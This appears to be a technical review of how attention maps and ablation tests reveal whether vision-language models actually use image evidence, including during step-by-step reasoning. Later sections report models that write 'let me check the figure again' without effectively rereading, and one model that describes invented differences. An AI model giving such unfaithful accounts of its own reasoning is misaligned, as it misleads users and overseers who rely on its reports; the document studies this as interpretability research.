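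To test steering, Kadir and Sonntag used grids of four photographs and forced the heads to put all of their attention on one photograph. They measured how much more probable the right answer was when the heads attended to the correct photograph than when they attended to a wrong one. None of the twelve sets steered the answer better than random heads from the same layers. Single random sets produced differences from −0.34 to +0.84, so comparing a chosen set with only one random set, as some earlier work did, provides very weak evidence of steering.

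If forcing almost any 100 heads to attend to a photograph can push the answer towards it, a successful push doesn't show that those heads normally carry the answer. Similarly, if an experiment increases attention to a region and the answer changes to match, this shows that attention to the region can affect the answer, but not that it did so in the original run.

### An attention map trained to point

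Researchers can also train attention to focus on relevant regions. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) added a module called a visual grounder to a vision-language model. When the model writes down a detail to check, such as the colour of an object, the grounder attends to the vision encoder's output and returns a few vectors, which the model uses as it continues. During the last stage of training, a right answer earned a larger reward if the grounder's attention also resembled a map from another vision-language model.

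The training therefore rewards the grounder for attending to the regions that the other model's map highlights. The grounder's attention is also much closer to its output than the attention in an ordinary language model, where information can take many routes through dozens of layers. Even if a deletion test showed that the answer depends on the regions the grounder's map highlights, that would be little reason to trust maps from models without this training. Such a result also wouldn't show that the answer depended on what the grounder passed on, because covering an object also removes it from the model's ordinary image tokens.

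### Heat maps optimised for deletion

If the question is which region the answer depends on, we could search for that region directly. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, adapted a method that does so by adjusting a heat map $H$ until it minimises

$$f(\text{image with } H \text{ blurred}) - f(\text{only } H \text{ left sharp}) + g(H)$$

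Here $f$ measures how probable the model finds its original answer, and $g$ penalises maps that are large or ragged. The first term favours maps that cover the regions necessary for the answer, and the second favours maps that cover regions sufficient for it. In the example with two road signs, a map over only one sign would score well on the second term but not on the first, because the model could still get the answer from the other sign. A map would have to cover both signs to score well on both terms.

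Long answers need some care because many of their words don't depend on the image. When LLaVA-1.5 answered that Leonardo da Vinci had created a painting, most of the later pieces of the name remained just as probable with a blurred image, since they follow from the start of the name. Xing and colleagues compared each word's probability with and without the image,

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid \text{image}) - \log P(a_t \mid \text{blurred image})$$

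where $a_t$ is the $t$-th word or piece of a word, given everything before it. They kept only those with a high ratio and left out the first word of the answer, which mostly sets the form of the sentence.

On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about visual details that CLIP tends to miss, the optimised maps for LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.37 on deletion (lower is better) and 0.81 on insertion (higher is better). Gradient-weighted relevancy maps scored 0.78 and 0.42. The comparison is somewhat circular, since the optimised maps were built to score well on deletion and insertion. It does show that the answers depended strongly on some regions and that the relevancy maps often missed them.

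The search for an optimised map may find a pattern of blurring that happens to disrupt the model, instead of finding the evidence for the answer. The penalty on ragged maps reduces this risk but can't remove it.

### Answers that barely depend on the image

Sometimes no region is necessary because the model hardly needs the image. Xing and colleagues blurred the whole image and measured how much the probability of the original answer fell. For LLaVA-1.5, it fell by less than 30% on a quarter of the MMVP questions, although MMVP is meant to test vision. The same was true of 7.5% and 8.9% of questions on two other visual benchmarks. For Cambrian, a model that combines several vision encoders, the figures were between 1.1% and 4.2%.

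Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing without Looking* that it is unclear how far benchmark accuracy reflects reliance on visual evidence, although people often take it as a sign of grounded visual understanding. The results with blurred images suggest that models differ considerably in how much they rely on visual evidence.

A model may attend to the relevant region even when it hardly needs the image. For example, it may attend to the donut and carry its content to the final position, yet answer "A donut" because the question suggests a breakfast. The measurement, content and route premises would hold, but the inference would still fail at the last step. Blurring the whole image is a way to detect this before interpreting a map, and it only requires the model to answer once more.

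### Unnatural inputs

A model's reaction to a grey square may have little to do with the evidence underneath it. Few photographs contain grey squares, and the model may treat one as an object or as a sign that something is hidden. In *AnswerMap*, blurring the cells instead of greying them out gave almost the same results on TextVQA, so the choice of filling didn't matter much there. But a blurred patch is unusual too, and so is a long thin strip shown without the rest of the picture.

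Covering a random region for comparison controls for the general effect of covering something, but not for what was covered. A random square usually falls on background, and hiding a wall disturbs a scene less than hiding a prominent object. For the question "What is on the plate?", a fairer control would be to cover the mug, which is about as prominent as the donut but irrelevant to the answer.

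Some answers are also much easier to change than others. *AnswerMap* covered a random region of the image in cases where Qwen3-VL-4B had answered "yes" to a POPE question. This changed 1.4% of the answers when the object was in the image and 11.2% when it was absent. A deletion test on uncertain answers will therefore find more changes whatever region it covers, so maps should be compared on the same questions, as they were in that paper.

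The same experiment shows that a false answer can depend on the image. When the researchers covered the region that *AnswerMap* highlighted, 69.5% of the false "yes" answers changed. This suggests that something in the region supported those answers, perhaps an object that looked like the one in the question, although the researchers describe a hallucinated claim as "anchored nowhere". By the strict definition, the model read out the region in these cases but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

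Blocking attention inside the model avoids strange pixels, but it puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself.

Swapping the content of a region is often the better test, because the edited image can look natural and we can predict the new answer. If we replace the donut with a bagel and the model answers "A bagel", the answer depends on what is on the plate, since an edit that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce exactly that answer. Swapping also helps when two regions contain the same information. If we repaint the left road sign to read "Oak Street", the model may still answer "Elm Street" because of the sign on the right. But if "Oak Street" becomes more probable than it was with the original photograph, the left sign must have influenced the model's output.

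## Attention to the image during step-by-step reasoning

Most of the experiments so far concern answers of a word or two, but many current models write out their reasoning first, often over hundreds of tokens. Each new token can attend to the image, the question and everything the model has already written, so a fact from the image can also reach the answer through the model's own text.

### A number read from a chart

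Suppose a bar chart shows how many donuts a bakery sold each day of the week. The user asks how much the bakery made on Friday if it earns 2 dollars per donut and has daily costs of 30 dollars. At step 2 of its reasoning, the model writes "The Friday bar reaches 45." Steps 3 to 8 deal with the price and the costs. At step 9 it writes "45 × 2 − 30 = 60" and answers 60 dollars.

At step 9 the model can take the 45 from its own earlier text, so an attention map drawn from the final answer may be dark over the Friday bar even though the answer depends on that bar. If the bar had reached 50, the model would have written "50" at step 2 and answered 70. A map from the position just before "45" in step 2 is more useful, because the hidden state there produces the number.

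Averaging the map over the whole response doesn't solve the problem. Suppose only three tokens in a 200-token response attend to the Friday bar, each with a weight of 0.10. The bar's average weight is then 3 × 0.10 / 200 = 0.0015. A visual attention sink that gets a weight of 0.01 from every token would look almost seven times as bright.

### Why attention to the image fades

*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) tracked attention during reasoning on four benchmarks, averaging over all layers and heads. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, found a similar decline and concluded that visual information enters early and that the image tokens contribute much less afterward.

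Part of this decline is a matter of arithmetic. For one head, let $E_{\text{image}}$ be the sum of the exponentiated attention scores of all image tokens, and $E_{\text{text}}$ the same sum for the text. The image's share of the attention is

$$\frac{E_{\text{image}}}{E_{\text{image}} + E_{\text{text}}}$$

If both sums are 10, the image's share of attention is 50%. If the growing text raises $E_{\text{text}}$ to 30, the share falls to 25%, even though the query matches the image tokens as well as before.

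The decline in attention to the image may also do little harm if the model has already written down what it needs. *GeoReason* (2026) cites an experiment that removed the image halfway through the reasoning. Accuracy on a hard subset of MathVista, a collection of visual maths problems, fell only from 43.1% to 40.9%. The model may have read the relevant numbers by then, or it may never have needed the image. Removing the image from the start would help distinguish these explanations.

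### Cutting off the image partway through

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested when a model still needs the image. They used attention knockout to stop the answer's tokens from attending to the image, either after a set number of tokens or from a set layer onwards, while leaving everything the model had already computed in place. They mainly tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B and repeated several experiments on InternVL3-14B. The tasks were counting coloured shapes in drawings, counting objects in photographs (TallyQA) and naming an object's colour (GQA).

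When the model gave only a final answer to the counting questions, preventing the answer's tokens from attending to the image made no observed difference, as long as the question's tokens could still attend to it. When the model first reasoned in up to 120 words, the same block reduced accuracy by 24 to 28 percentage points on one set of drawings. The loss was about a third smaller when the block began after 32 tokens instead of after one, and small when it began after 64. On TallyQA, the loss had already faded when the block began after 32 tokens.

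The instruction to reason doesn't explain this loss, because the model showed no loss when it received the same instruction but had to give its answer first. Giving the model a written list of every object's colour, shape and location removed the loss on the drawings, but the same list without the colours didn't. The loss therefore seems to depend on whether the text contains the facts needed to answer the question.

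Written reasoning can thus make a model more dependent on the image while it answers. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) also suggests this. When only the first few layers processed the image tokens, two 7-billion-parameter models did better if they answered immediately than if they reasoned first.

Osaka and colleagues also chose when to block the image based on what the model had written so far. In this task, the model first named the quarter of a drawing that contained a certain shape, then counted the objects of a given colour there. Blocking the image just before the model wrote the first colour it needed reduced accuracy by 16.7 points, but blocking it once the text contained enough to determine the count caused no loss. In the chart example, these would correspond to blocking the image just before and just after the model wrote "45".

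In a further test, Osaka and colleagues replaced the image tokens' keys and values with those from a drawing with a different correct count. The model's answers shifted towards the new count when the replacement was made before it had written the colours, but not when it was made afterwards. Recolouring an object elsewhere in the drawing barely affected accuracy, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the shift. It is less clear whether writing the colours down made the image unnecessary, since the model may already have settled on an answer by then.

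The words are also not the only thing that carries information forward, because the hidden states at text positions can hold image content too. To test this, Osaka and colleagues fixed the first 64 tokens of a response and had Qwen2.5-VL-32B continue from them. They varied whether the question's tokens could attend to the image, and whether the tokens after the 64th could. Accuracy, in percent, was:

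| Source of the first 64 tokens | Can the question attend to the image? | Image available after token 64 | Image blocked after token 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run with question access | Yes | 87 | 81 |
| Run with question access | No | 80 | 66 |
| Run without question access | Yes | 83 | 67 |
| Run without question access | No | 69 | 33 |

The late block lowered accuracy more when the question's tokens had no access to the image, even though the words were identical. In the last row, accuracy fell to what the model would get by always giving the same one of the three possible counts. A transcript of the reasoning therefore doesn't show everything the model has retained from the image.

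### Claims to look again

Models often interrupt their reasoning with a remark such as "Wait, let me check the figure again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models look at the image again after such a remark. They let a model reason about one image, added a remark of this kind, replaced the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer, and let the model continue. They used 800 image pairs, mostly maths problems and diagrams. All five volunteers who looked at samples of the pairs found every difference.

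For each model, Shi and colleagues compared an ordinary version with one trained to reason at length. The table gives the percentage of right answers, first under normal conditions and then after the swap:

| Model | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 → 46.6 | 76.0 → 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 70.5 → 49.6 | 81.1 → 26.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 → 61.8 | 84.9 → 36.6 |
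| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1 → 61.3 | 88.8 → 34.1 |
| Kimi-VL | 48.4 → 21.4 | 69.8 → 27.4 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 63.3 → 29.0 | 79.9 → 19.6 |

The reasoning versions lost more in every pair. The paper's abstract calls them nearly three times as vulnerable, but this fits only the three larger Qwen3-VL models. In the other pairs, the reasoning version's drop was 1.6 to 1.8 times the other version's. The first score in each cell seems to come from the original images, although the paper defines it as accuracy on the replacements. Measured against the replacements, the largest model's drop is about 50 points instead of 55.

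In one example, the model had estimated the lengths of the bars in a chart and concluded that the bar labelled "Burlywood" was not the shortest. Burlywood was the shortest bar in the replacement chart, but the model repeated the old lengths and conclusion.

Shi and colleagues reprocessed all of the text with the new image in place, so the only trace of the old image was what the model had written about it. That text was evidently enough to outweigh the new image. Accuracy fell as they kept more of the old reasoning. With only the first quarter of it, the largest reasoning model still got 67.5% right.

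The models could use the new image when a user sent a new message asking them to check again, and the largest reasoning model then got 85.4% right. Shi and colleagues attribute the contrast to attention to the image, which the user's message increased more than the model's own remark did.

Their measurements only partly support this. In one layer of the largest reasoning model, attention to the image rose from 1.35 to 2.41 (apparently percentages of all attention) after the model's own remark, and to 2.85 after the user's message. In another layer, attention was almost the same after the remark and the message, at 1.20 and 1.21, although accuracy differed by 51 points. These are totals over the whole image, so attention may have gone to different parts of it. But a rise in attention after "let me check" is clearly not enough to show that the model has checked.

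The amount of attention to the image has some effect on accuracy. When Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on the image in the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, its accuracy after the swap rose from 36.6% to 54.8%, still well below the 75.8% it scored on the replacement images alone.

Images don't normally change while a model is reasoning about them, so it is usually reasonable for the model to rely on what it has already written. In the swap test, the answers probably still depended on the first image, through the text the model had written about it. The failures show that looking again had too little effect to override that text, though the model may still have picked up some information from the second image.

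### Dark maps and wrong descriptions

In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model's written account contradicts the images. They made 3,000 pairs of photographs that differ in one to five places, where an object has changed colour, moved or disappeared, and asked 12 models about the differences. They distinguish "perceptual blindness", where the model gives the changed region little attention and guesses, from "perception-reasoning dissociation", where it attends to the right region but describes it wrongly.

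Lv and colleagues tried to tell the failures apart by comparing attention maps with token activation maps, which show where the image tokens' final states favour a given word. In one case, the model called two photographs identical even though the attention map was bright over food that differed between them. They take this as proof that the model ignored what it had seen, but as with the five-legged dog, attention may have carried the information that there was food but not how it differed. Neither kind of map can rule this out.

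Blindness is also hard to diagnose from a map, because a map drawn where the model writes "the same" can be dark over the changed object even if the model compared the photographs several sentences earlier. Lv and colleagues compared the maps only for individual examples, so their comparison doesn't show how common either failure is.

Their scores for whole models don't separate the two failures either. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% on detecting that there were differences, but only 58.3% of the differences it described were real. Lv and colleagues call this "seeing but lying", though the gap could also arise because noticing that two pictures differ is easier than working out how. The prompt also specified how many differences to find, based on the model's own earlier count, which may have encouraged it to invent some.

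They trace blindness partly to the decline in attention during reasoning. When they increased attention to the image in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its detection score rose only from 42.8% to 45.2%. The increase in attention was small, about a tenth in the early layers, so this result is weak evidence for or against their explanation.

### Testing for a fresh reading

Suppose that at step 8 of the bakery problem, the model writes "Let me check the chart again. The Friday bar does reach 45." If the attention map for this step is bright over the Friday bar, the model may have reread the chart, or it may have copied "45" from step 2. To find out, we could change "45" to "50" in step 2 and leave the chart alone. If the model still writes "45" at step 8, it must have got the number from the chart or from earlier hidden states that still hold it. We could then block attention from the tokens of step 8 to the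 image. If the model no longer writes "45", it had probably reread the chart, although the block may also have disrupted it in other ways.

If the model repeats "50" instead, it may not have read the bar again, or the new reading may have been too weak to outweigh the text. We could check whether "45" is more probable at step 8 than with the image blocked.

Attention can more easily rule out that a model took new information from the image during a step than confirm that it did. If no head in any layer gives the chart any weight during step 8, no new information from the image can reach that step's tokens. An averaged heat map can't show that every head ignored the chart, because in a model with 1,000 heads, one head that gives half its attention to the Friday bar adds only 0.0005 to the average.
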